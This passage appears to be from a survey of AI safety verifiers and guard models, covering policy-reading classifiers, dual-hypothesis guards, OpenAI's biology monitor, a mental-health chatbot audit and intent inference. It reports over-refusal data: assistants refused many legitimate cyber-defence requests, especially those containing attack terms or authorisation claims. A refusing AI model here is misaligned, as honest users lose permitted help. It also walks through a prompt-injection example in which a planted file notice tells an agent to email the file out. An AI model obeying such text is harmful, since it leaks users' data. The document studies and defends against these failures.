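A verifier that reads a written policy can apply a new rule on the next call, whereas a trained classifier would need new labelled examples and retraining. If the service decides to let repair technicians ask about customers' laptops, for example, someone only has to add that rule to the policy. OpenAI found this approach especially useful for new or changing harms, subtle subjects that small classifiers handle badly, and cases where developers have too few examples to train on.

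OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner through *reinforcement fine-tuning*. The model received policies and texts to label, and earned a reward when its judgement matched that of human experts. This taught it to work out how a policy applies to a case, even when it has not seen the policy before. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and devotes a lot of resources to checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

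OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares Safety Reasoner and the two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard with general models on three tests. One gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly. Another used the public moderation dataset from Markov and colleagues, and the third used ToxicChat, a public dataset of messages that people sent to an open-source chatbot.

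| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column look low because the test is strict. If it used five policies and a model judged texts correctly under each one 88% of the time, with independent errors, the model would get all five right on only 53% of texts. OpenAI does not report how many policies it used, so the column is useful for comparing models but gives little indication of how often a verdict under a single policy is wrong.

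The gpt-oss-safeguard models are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, so the last rows show what the fine-tuning added. It raised accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points on the multi-policy test, which most resembles reading an unfamiliar policy, but raised F1 on the public datasets by only about 2.5 to 4 points. Model size mattered much less, and on ToxicChat the 20-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher than the 120-billion one.

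The F1 scores on public data partly measure how well a policy matches someone else's labels. For ToxicChat, OpenAI wrote a short prompt based on its own policies, and a model that applied this prompt perfectly would still lose points wherever ToxicChat's labellers had judged differently. A classifier trained on ToxicChat learns the labellers' judgments directly. This may partly explain why OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI suggests training a dedicated classifier for more complex risks, where the extra accuracy may justify the work.

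### Arguing for both readings

A verifier that reasons can still settle on one reading of a request too early. Developers often train these verifiers on explanations from a larger model that has already seen the correct label. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, argue that this teaches a verifier to justify a conclusion without weighing the alternative. Their verifier, ARBITER, must generate an argument that the request is harmful and another that it is harmless before it decides.

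For the laptop question, ARBITER would first write a *safe hypothesis*, perhaps that the user is locked out of their own computer, and then an *unsafe hypothesis*, perhaps that the user has stolen it. It would then compare the two in a *deliberation*, choose one, and return a label. If it labels a request unsafe, it also quotes the words that made it unsafe. Each hypothesis is about 24 tokens long, and the deliberation is about 40. ARBITER is instructed to rely on concrete evidence in the prompt and avoid speculation, so it would probably label the laptop question safe without further context.

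ARBITER uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which generated its own training examples. The model produced each hypothesis separately, without seeing the correct label, and then compared the hypotheses in random order so that it would not learn to favour the first one. Islam and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these texts and the correct labels.

Ordinary fine-tuning averages the error over all the tokens in the output. If an output has 120 tokens and the label is one of them, the label contributes only 1/120 of the training signal. ARBITER's loss instead averages the error within each part of the output and then adds the parts:

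*L* = *L*(label) + *L*(quoted words) + 0.5 *L*(winner) + 0.2 *L*(alignment) + 0.1 *L*(reasoning) + 0.1 *L*(format).

The label now has a weight of 1 however long the reasoning is. The alignment term pulls the model's internal representation of the deliberation towards its representation of the hypothesis that matches the correct label. For unsafe requests, it also pulls the representation of the deliberation towards that of the quoted words.

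Islam and colleagues trained separate versions of ARBITER on three sets of labelled prompts (AEGIS2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat) and tested each version on all three. In the table, F1 is the average of three training runs, and the error rates come from a single run.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 87.2% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
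| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 84.2% | 12.3% | 15.5% |
| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | 71.8% | 3.0% | 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 81.9% | 38.5% | 7.8% |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 89.1% | 6.2% | 13.7% |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 68.0% | 5.2% | 12.2% |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | 78.9% | 12.6% | 26.1% |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 73.4% | 6.7% | 36.3% |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 82.3% | 2.3% | 9.7% |

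On the kind of data it was trained for, ARBITER did about as well as the best existing guards. It scored 89.10% on WildGuardMix, compared with 89.02% for GuardReasoner-8B, a reasoning guard trained on explanations from GPT-4o. On ToxicChat it scored 82.30%, compared with 82.21% for a dedicated ToxicChat classifier. Both gaps are smaller than the normal variation between ARBITER's training runs. On AEGIS2.0 it came second, 0.3 points behind a guard that does no reasoning. Its advantage was clearer on unfamiliar data, where it had the highest F1 in five of six comparisons with guards trained on the same dataset.

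A verifier's error rate can change greatly with the data. The version of ARBITER trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flagged 6.2% of harmless prompts in the WildGuardMix test set and 38.5% in AEGIS2.0. The two datasets probably have different standards for what counts as unsafe, and ARBITER learned its standard from its training labels, since its instructions define "unsafe" in a single sentence. Although it reasons before it decides, it depends on those labels much as an ordinary classifier does. A service could instead use a verifier that reads written policies and give it the AEGIS2.0 rules, but this would help only if the model applied them well.

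ARBITER did much better on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests whether guards overreact to alarming words, such as "kill" in the earlier question about a child process. The WildGuardMix version wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts and missed 3.0% of the harmful ones. A service with a crude first stage would send its verifier many prompts like these.

It is less certain how much arguing both sides contributes to ARBITER's performance. Islam and colleagues also used the same loss to train a version that reasoned freely, without the two hypotheses. ARBITER scored higher in seven of nine comparisons, and its F1 was about one point higher on average across all nine. With ordinary fine-tuning, however, two-sided reasoning did worse than no reasoning in eight of nine cases, and in one of them F1 fell from 71.9% to 49.9%. The new loss clearly matters a lot. Islam and colleagues did not use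 it to train a version that gave only a label and quoted words, so their results cannot show whether a guard trained this way needs to write out any reasoning.

### Reasoning without writing it out

ARBITER's reasoning takes time. On an Nvidia H100 processor, it needed 0.66 seconds per prompt when handling batches of 50, compared with 0.07 seconds for a guard that does not reason. In a later test, ARBITER needed almost ten seconds when it handled one prompt at a time, as it might for a user waiting for a reply.

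*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports the later test and introduced a successor called LR-Guard in October. LR-Guard adds 32 special tokens to the end of the prompt, eight for each of the two hypotheses and sixteen for the deliberation, instead of writing out the reasoning. The model uses these tokens, which are not words, for internal computation. It processes all of them in one pass, whereas ARBITER has to produce its reasoning one token at a time.

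During training, ARBITER was LR-Guard's teacher. Through the loss, LR-Guard was trained to have internal states similar to ARBITER's at each stage of reasoning and to give the two labels similar probabilities. Where ARBITER's label was wrong, LR-Guard did not learn from ARBITER's label or deliberation, and learned less from ARBITER's hypotheses. LR-Guard also learned directly from the correct labels, so it could outperform ARBITER.

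LR-Guard had a higher F1 than ARBITER in six of the nine combinations of training and test data. The differences were mostly small, from 1.4 points lower to 1.4 points higher. Given one prompt at a time, it returned a label and quoted words in 0.51 seconds, 19 times as fast as ARBITER. In batches of 50, it was 11 times as fast.

LR-Guard raised F1 from 82.3% to 83.7% when trained and tested on ToxicChat, but F1 doesn't show how the balance of errors changed, which could matter to a service. In the runs for which Islam and colleagues give error rates, LR-Guard wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts instead of 2.3%, but missed 14.6% of harmful ones instead of 9.7%. A service that uses its verifier mainly to prevent wrongful refusals might prefer LR-Guard. A service more worried about harmful requests might keep ARBITER and accept the delay, or try adjusting LR-Guard's threshold.

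### How far to trust the written reasons

A verifier's reasons can help a moderator review a refusal or a policy writer find an unclear rule, but they can also be wrong. In its technical report, OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy it was given. A moderator might therefore read a convincing argument about a rule that does not exist. OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning directly because it wants people to be able to see how the model reaches its decisions, and training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasons could make them less revealing.

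Two annotators read ARBITER's reasoning for 200 prompts and found that it supported the final label in about 85% of cases. The reasoning agreed with the correct label about 80% of the time. ARBITER's error rates on the same dataset imply that its final labels are correct about 86% of the time, so the label seems to be somewhat more reliable than the reasoning that precedes it.

To test whether ARBITER's verdict depends on the words it quotes from a request, Islam and colleagues deleted those words from prompts that ARBITER had correctly called unsafe and ran it again. Its average probability for "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the dataset, so the verdict clearly depends on these words. But deleting the most harmful words from a harmful request often makes it harmless, so any reasonable guard should show a drop, even one that quoted the words for a different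 reason.

LR-Guard can write an explanation on request, but only after the verdict, using a separate set of weights trained to reproduce ARBITER's text. One annotator reviewed 100 examples and found that all three parts of the explanation kept the meaning of ARBITER's version in 72%, and that the deliberation agreed with LR-Guard's own label in 85%. When Islam and colleagues replaced LR-Guard's hidden states with states from a prompt with the opposite label, it generally became less confident in the correct label. This shows that the hidden states influence the verdict, but not that the written explanation describes them accurately.

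A service can automatically check that every rule the verifier cites exists and that every phrase it quotes appears in the request. These checks would catch some invented reasons, but they would miss a real rule applied wrongly. To catch that mistake, a reviewer has to read the request and the policy as well as the explanation.

### A monitor that judges answers

The biological risk monitor that OpenAI built for GPT-5 has two stages. A fast classifier first checks only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model acts as the verifier and classifies which part of a biological threat taxonomy the assistant's answer belongs to, if any. The verifier therefore receives a student's question about cell division as well as a request for help with a pathogen. Detecting biology is easier than estimating danger, but the verifier has to process a lot of harmless content as a result.

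The most important parts of the taxonomy are three categories:

- *Biological weaponization* covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as ways to avoid the screening of DNA orders.
- *High-risk dual-use biology* covers help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even if that person is working on a vaccine.
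- *Low-risk dual-use biology* covers general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

The line between the two dual-use categories depends on what the answer would enable someone to do, whatever the user's reasons. A detailed protocol should get the same verdict whether the user is a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. OpenAI meets researchers' legitimate needs separately, through an access programme that vets organisations and then gives them detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking weaponization. This means the verifier doesn't have to judge a stranger's honesty from a few lines of text, but researchers without special access may not get useful answers.

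The monitor covers all traffic to GPT-5's thinking models and runs several times in each conversation turn. It scans the user's message, any calls to external tools and the final answer, so a harmless-looking question can still lead to a block if the answer contains too much practical detail.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also applies this design to chemical and cyber risks. The monitor blocks some dual-use help that the assistant's own training might allow, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or, for users outside the access programme, developing chains of software exploits. OpenAI tested the monitor on difficult cases checked by experts, including borderline conversations from real traffic, cases from its investigations team and synthetic examples. It reports that the reasoning model performed about as well as the one used with GPT-5.5. Since OpenAI chose these cases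 for their difficulty, the comparison gives little information about how many ordinary biology questions the monitor blocks by mistake.

SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested a safeguarded configuration of Astra with a set of biology requests called BioTIER. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It also refused more of the harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%. These results count both the assistant's own refusals and blocks by the safeguards around it, so they do not measure the verifier's accuracy on its own.

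### An audit of real conversations

Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, uses a verifier to find people at risk of suicide or self-injury. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 Ash conversations. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. The users in the audit had agreed to share their data for research and may differ from other users.

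Ash's first stage is a small model that reads *embeddings*, numerical representations of a text's meaning, and flags any user message that might be relevant. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages to remove false alarms. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. With a false positive, someone sees an unnecessary banner, which is usually a smaller problem than a wrongful refusal. The conversational model, which works independently of the two classifiers, is also trained to detect risk and offer crisis resources.

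For the audit, another language model, the *judge*, read each conversation four times. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's classifiers had not. The audit used a stricter threshold for the December conversations because the September threshold had produced too many false alarms for the clinicians to review.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
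| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by Ash's classifiers | 300 | 156 |
| Left for clinicians to review | 276 | 68 |
| Clinicians confirmed suicide or self-injury risk | 45 | 35 |
| Of these, Ash had offered crisis resources | 42 | 35 |

The classifiers missed 80 conversations in which clinicians confirmed a risk. In 77 of them, the conversational model had offered crisis resources anyway. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one of those three, Ash persuaded the user to contact another person but gave no hotline number.

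The table also shows that the two classifiers together caught at most 85% of the conversations involving real risk. Clinicians did not review the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifiers had flagged. If all 456 involved real risk, the classifiers caught 456 of 536 such conversations, and a smaller share if some were false alarms. The audit does not separate conversations that the first stage never flagged from those that the verifier wrongly cleared. It also gives no figure for the verifier's precision, the quality it was added to improve, because clinicians checked only conversations the classifiers had missed.

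Stamatis and colleagues report that a language model caught every risky conversation in a random sample and correctly cleared 99.2% of the others. That model was the audit's judge, which is not part of Ash. Clinicians who could not see the automated results reviewed 600 conversations and found six with suicide or self-injury content. The judge had flagged all six, along with five that had no such content. With so few cases, its true recall could be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

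Ash had offered crisis resources in all six conversations, so the audit concludes that the whole system misses a risk in at most about 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the sampled conversations contained any risk, so a 0.5% miss rate would mean that the system misses about half of the conversations that do. The results are consistent with a very good system, but the sample is too small to rule out a much worse one.

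One user had invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. Later in the conversation, the user wrote only in this code. The classifiers did not flag these messages because they never mentioned self-harm. The conversational model recognised what the symbols meant and offered crisis resources.

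## What the verifier can and cannot tell about intent

A verifier can judge harmfulness from the request and the answer, but it needs surrounding evidence to estimate intent. The text contains the user's purpose only if the user reveals it, and users can lie. Context mattered in a similar way for the Ash user's symbols, which made sense only to a reader who had seen the earlier explanation of the code.

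Harmfulness and intent can also point in opposite directions:

| | Harmless answer | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Good intent** | A laptop's owner asks which charger fits it | A chemistry teacher planning a safety lesson asks how to make a nerve agent |
| **Bad intent** | A thief asks which charger fits a stolen laptop | A man planning an attack asks how to make a nerve agent |

Judging by intent and judging by harmfulness lead to the same decision for the owner and the attacker, but they conflict for the thief and the teacher, where harmfulness is the better guide. Refusing to name a charger for the thief would protect almost nobody. Giving the teacher the instructions would be dangerous, because the teacher could pass them on or might not be a teacher.

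The question about getting into a Windows laptop without the password falls between these extremes. The answer is useful to an owner and moderately harmful in a thief's hands, so the right decision depends heavily on who is asking.

### When honest and malicious users send the same text

Suppose 1,000 people send the laptop question in exactly the same words. Of these, 980 own the laptop or have the owner's permission, and 20 are thieves. The verifier receives the same input each time. If it judges the request harmful, the service turns away all 20 thieves and all 980 honest users. If it judges the request harmless, the service answers everyone. Flagging 30% of the requests at random would stop about 6 thieves and turn away about 294 honest users, so about 2% of the people flagged would be thieves, the same share as in the whole group.

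A larger model or longer reasoning would not help, because the inputs contain no difference for it to find. For any text *x*,

*P*(flagged | *x*, malicious) = *P*(flagged | *x*, honest).

The best the verifier can do is estimate the proportion of malicious users among those who send *x*, which here is 2%.

Even the 2% figure has to come from outside the text. A service could estimate it from investigations or reports of stolen devices, but these would miss thieves who were never caught. The verifier's estimate would depend on its training data, which may contain a very different mix of users.

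Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the intent themselves. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, paired each query with a benign and a malicious motive. In one benign version, a camper who wants to learn survival skills asks how to make a fire without matches. Human annotators labelled each combination of query and motive, with instructions to use "ambiguous" if both readings were reasonable. A verifier that receives only the query about fire cannot determine which motive the user has.

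### What each kind of evidence adds

Additional evidence helps if it is more common among malicious users than among honest ones, or less common. The updated odds are

odds of malice after the evidence = odds before × *P*(evidence | malicious) / *P*(evidence | honest).

For the laptop question, the starting odds of malice are 20 to 980. Suppose 6 of the 20 thieves had mentioned earlier that the laptop came out of someone else's bag, and 1 of the 980 honest users had said the same, perhaps because she works in a lost property office. Among these seven people, the odds of malice are 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. The table compares this with other evidence, using invented numbers.

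| What the verifier knows | Honest users | Thieves | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 980 | 20 | 2% |
| The user said the laptop came from someone else's bag | 1 | 6 | 86% |
| The user claims to be a repair technician, and 1% of thieves make this claim | 40 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| The user makes the same claim, and every thief makes it | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| An employer has confirmed the repair job, and one thief in 1,000 can obtain such a confirmation | 40 | 0.02 | 0.05% |

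The technician's claim lowers the estimate as long as few thieves make it. If thieves learn that the claim works, it becomes a reason for suspicion. Confirmation of the repair job stays useful for longer because a thief cannot get it just by typing a sentence.

Wording is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is also among the easiest to fake, since a malicious user can easily rephrase a request. It can also count against honest users who need the same vocabulary as attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three assistants tested, all released in 2024, refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals. The refusal rate was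 30.5% for requests with terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the others.

Campbell and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict which requests the assistants would refuse. A classifier that used only the presence of attack terms or a claim of authorisation had an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing, while one that used embeddings of the full request reached 0.83. The assistants therefore probably did more than match words, and seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack but none of those about reading log files. A verifier that relied on the same resemblance would repeat these mistakes.

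Earlier turns can reveal a purpose that the latest message does not. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, where signs that the user may intend harm typically emerge only from the conversation as a whole. Astra had to detect the pattern and calm the situation. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these tests, but they score the safety of the assistant's response. An assistant could pass by being cautious without correctly inferring what the user wanted, so the gains are only indirect evidence of how well Astra infers intent.

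OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an earlier round of improvements to ChatGPT improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, so the figures do not show how many failures remain.

A malicious user can leave incriminating details out of a conversation or open with an innocent story. But an admission is usually stronger evidence than an innocent explanation, because few honest users would falsely say that they took a laptop from someone else's bag. The verifier still has to allow for exceptions, such as novelists and people making jokes.

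Other conversations can help show intent when a user reveals a purpose in one and makes a request in another. For example, a man might write on Monday that he wants to hurt a former colleague and ask on Wednesday, in a new conversation, what time an office building closes. The question looks harmless by itself. To connect such conversations, OpenAI uses *safety summaries*, short factual notes that a model trained for safety reasoning writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern.

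In tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A factual error in a summary could make a later, harmless request look dangerous.

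Astra's card describes a similar safeguard called *safety context*, which combines safety signals from different conversations. OpenAI ran the tests of implicit harmful intent both on the model alone and with this safeguard. A user can avoid this kind of check by opening a second account, and if a family shares an account, the safeguard may combine one person's warning signs with another's questions. The published tests concern self-harm and violence, so using the safeguard on the laptop question would go beyond them. OpenAI said in May 2026 that it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

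A stated profession is easy to fake, and assistants may treat it as a warning sign. In the cyber defence competition, the assistants refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned a defensive role or authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims and reworded the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. This comparison is more informative than the first because the tasks stayed the same. The refusal rate was highest, at 50%, for requests that contained both a claim of authorisation and attack terms.

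Campbell and colleagues suggest that the claims led to more refusals because they draw attention to a sensitive subject, or because the assistants learned to associate them with jailbreaks. Some suspicion is reasonable on a public service if attackers often claim to be security researchers. But every claim in the competition was consistent with legitimate work, so the extra refusals only hurt honest users. The overall refusal rate implies that fewer than 150 of the 2,390 requests contained such a claim, so the rates are less certain than one might expect from the size of the dataset.

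The assistant can also ask the user to explain. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) includes a test of whether assistants refuse ambiguous requests too readily. An assistant passes if it helps with the legitimate reading or asks the user to clarify their intent. Asking "Is this your laptop?" gives an honest user a chance to continue, but a thief can also say yes. A question about something the service can check, such as a repair order number, would give the verifier better evidence.

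Verified identity is harder to fake because someone other than the user confirms it. A thief would need to steal a technician's account, deceive the employer or already work there. The service should give the verifier this information separately from the user's message, because otherwise anyone could type that their employer had approved the job. Verification shows who holds an account and perhaps what work they are allowed to do, but a real technician could still break into a customer's laptop for private reasons. Campbell and colleagues argue that models should be able to use the explicit, auditable authorisation used in real security work, though their experiment tested only what users said about themselves.

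### Reading intent in difficult prompts

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, studied prompts much like those that a band rule would escalate. They trained an ensemble of classifiers on part of WildGuardMix and kept prompts from the rest to which the ensemble gave a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. Of these prompts, 70.1% have the label "adversarial" in WildGuardMix, meaning they disguise a harmful request or otherwise try to mislead a safety system. For each prompt, annotators wrote one sentence about what the user wanted and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The resulting dataset, AIMS, contains 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

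People often disagreed about these prompts. With ratings reduced to safe or harmful, Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both labels were equally common, two annotators would have agreed about 78% of the time. The new labels also matched the original WildGuardMix labels for only 72% of prompts. When a verifier disagrees with a label on an uncertain request, it may therefore be wrong, or its judgment may match that of another reasonable person.

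The descriptions of intent varied too. Ferrao and colleagues compared them using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, where 1 means the same direction. Two people's descriptions of the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.62, while Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions averaged 0.50 against the human ones. This suggests that a small model is worse than a person at describing intent, though similarity scores can also reflect differences in phrasing.

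Ferrao and colleagues then tested whether learning to describe intent makes a classifier better at detecting harm. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B to write its reasoning, a description of the user's intent and a label. They rewarded one version for giving the correct label in the correct format. For the other, they also required a description of intent that a second model, Gemma-3-27B, judged faithful to the human description. Both versions described the intent, so the comparison shows the effect of rewarding a faithful description. The table gives F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts.

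| Test data | Reward for the label | Reward for the label and intent |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 87.1% | 86.3% |
| XSTest | 90.4% | 95.8% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| ToxicChat | 68.5% | 74.3% |
| OpenAI moderation | 79.8% | 80.9% |
| Average | 81.8% | 83.6% |

The intent reward helped most on XSTest and ToxicChat but lowered the score on two of the other three datasets. The trained model's average was higher than that of GPT-5.4 without extra training, which scored 81.5%. Gemma agreed with a domain expert on whether an intent was faithful in 74 of 100 sampled cases, so the reward contained many errors. Two human raters agreed with each other 80% of the time.

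Other ways of training on intent had less consistent results. Training on a larger model's reasoning plus intent worked better than training on the reasoning alone in 9 of 12 pairings of larger and smaller models. Another method taught the classifier to prefer human descriptions of intent to its own mistaken ones. Its best versions raised the average F1 from 79.2% to 81.2%, but its two variants averaged 79.5% and 78.6% across ten sets of training pairs, close to the starting point.

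A classifier can misread a prompt's intent, or it can describe the intent correctly and still give the wrong label. The first classifier that Ferrao and colleagues fine-tuned on AIMS made both mistakes. On WildGuardTest, 69% of its errors were harmful prompts that it labeled safe, often because its description of the intent repeated the prompt's cover story. On ToxicChat, it sometimes described a harmless aim correctly but still labeled the prompt harmful. In six such cases, the later model trained with reinforcement learning wrote a very similar description and gave the correct label. A service that logs the inferred intent separately from the label could find both kinds of mistake and correct each differently.

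These experiments show that human descriptions of intent can help a classifier judge harm. The accuracy of those descriptions is unknown, because the annotators had only the prompt and nobody knew what its writer would have done with an answer. If an annotator accepted a false cover story, the classifier would have earned a reward for repeating it.

### Whether the user or injected text caused an action

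An *agent*, a language model that can use tools such as email, poses a different problem. A file or web page that it reads may contain instructions planted by an attacker, known as a *prompt injection*. If the agent then tries to do something harmful, the user may have had nothing to do with it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, describe a security system that tries to identify the cause of a doubtful action. It checks a proposed tool call in up to three steps:

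1. A set of rules gives the call a risk score from 0 to 1, based on the tool and what the agent wants to do with it. The system approves calls with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to the next step.
2. A language model considers the call in context and labels it "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe".
3. If the label is "uncertain", the model examines the agent's reasoning and the sources of the text it has read. It then decides whether the user's legitimate intent or injected text probably caused the call. If it chooses injected text, the system blocks the call and restores an earlier saved state.

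For example, a user asks an agent to summarise a file that contains a fake notice from a system administrator. The notice contains an instruction to email the file to an outside address, and the agent tries to send it. People often email files for good reasons, so the second step might return "uncertain". In the third step, the model could identify that the address appeared only in the file and that the user never asked for an email.

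The source of a piece of text is useful evidence because the system records it, so a sentence in a file keeps its source label even if it is written as if it came from the user. This helps less when the attacker's text arrives inside the user's own message, as in one of the attacks that Lin and colleagues tested. The third step also considers only legitimate user intent and injected text. A malicious user who directly asks for a harmful action fits neither, so identifying the source of an instruction does not establish that the person who gave it is honest.

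Lin and colleagues tested the system on 200 tasks, both without attacks and under five types of attack. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-thinking mode and a simple agent, the system reduced unsafe behaviour from 51.2% to 28.7% and successful attacks from 49.2% to 26.4%. The agent still responded meaningfully to 94.3% of tasks, compared with 95.3% without protection. In a setup where a second agent reviewed each action, the completion rate dropped more, from 86.5% to 77.9%.

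These gains came from the whole system, which also filters incoming text and limits the agent's access to tools, so it is unclear how much the third step contributed. The tools were simulated, and GPT-4o-mini both made the safety checks and graded the final results. If it missed a type of attack during the task, it could well have missed that type again when grading.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

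Because intent is so hard to establish, OpenAI trains its assistants to produce *safe-completions*, which give as much help as the safety policy allows. The argument for this approach is that an answer's content can be checked even when a malicious user hides their purpose. Requiring the assistant to either answer or refuse also works badly for dual-use subjects, because a general explanation may be harmless while detailed instructions are not. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training reward that penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity. The assistant can earn a positive reward by helping directly or by guiding the user towards a safer alternative.

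OpenAI compared this method with refusal training in controlled experiments, and compared GPT-5 with the earlier model o3. It reports safer answers to dual-use requests, less severe remaining failures and much more helpful answers overall. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, since GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. OpenAI also compared GPT-5's faster model with GPT-4o and attributes significant improvements on requests for illicit help to safe-completions, but the same caution applies to that comparison.

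*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) independently tests how assistants handle changes in intent. Each of its 115 sets of prompts contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the versions differed in intent but had the same subject and level of detail. The tasks range from explaining a topic to improving a plan, and the subjects include fraud, privacy, weapons and computer attacks.

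Four human annotators accepted the OpenSafeIntent intent labels for 97.8% of the dual-use prompts and for every benign and malicious prompt. Agreement was much closer than on AIMS, but the tasks were different. The OpenSafeIntent annotators checked a proposed label on prompts written to make the intent clear or deliberately leave it open, while the AIMS annotators assigned their own labels to prompts that had already proved difficult for a classifier.

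The researchers tested 20 assistants and counted how often each one answered all three versions of a task safely. This count reveals failures that an average can hide. An assistant that fails one version of every task is safe on 67% of prompts but never on all three versions of a task. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 answered all three versions safely more often.

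The assistants' answers also varied across slightly different wordings of the same request. On average, they gave safe answers to all five phrasings of a dual-use request in only 53% of sets, unsafe answers to all five in 21%, and a mixture in 25%. The intent and task were the same throughout each set, so the mixed results came from the wording or from random variation.

Uppaal and colleagues then sorted the answers to dual-use requests by the kind of help they gave. Outright refusals were rare.

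| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the original request | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

A general answer to the laptop question might describe the weak points of Windows passwords without giving commands, while a safer alternative would help the user recover their own account. General answers were unsafe about as often as direct ones, possibly because they still revealed useful weaknesses or strategies. This suggests that leaving out the details is not enough to make a dual-use answer safe, and it supports the part of OpenAI's method that rewards guiding users towards safer alternatives.

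The assistants could often identify the right kind of response to a request even when they had answered it unsafely. Uppaal and colleagues showed each assistant the dual-use requests it had answered unsafely, without its earlier answers, and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, often replied that the request needed a limited answer or a refusal. In those cases, a separate check before answering could have prevented the failure, even without a more capable model.

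Judging answers is also difficult when intent is ambiguous. In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the severity of harm on a four-point scale. Compared with human ratings, its average error was 0.17 points for answers to benign prompts, 0.21 for malicious ones and 0.78 for dual-use ones. The human raters also differed most from one another on the dual-use answers, by 0.56 points. A service that judges the answer does not have to guess the user's purpose, but answers to dual-use requests are still the hardest to judge.

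### Where intent still matters

A service that considers only the answer can still treat some users wrongly. How much intent matters depends partly on severity. Suppose that helping an honest user is worth 1 unit and helping a malicious one costs *d* units. If *p* is the probability of malice, answering does more good than harm when

*p* < 1 / (1 + *d*).

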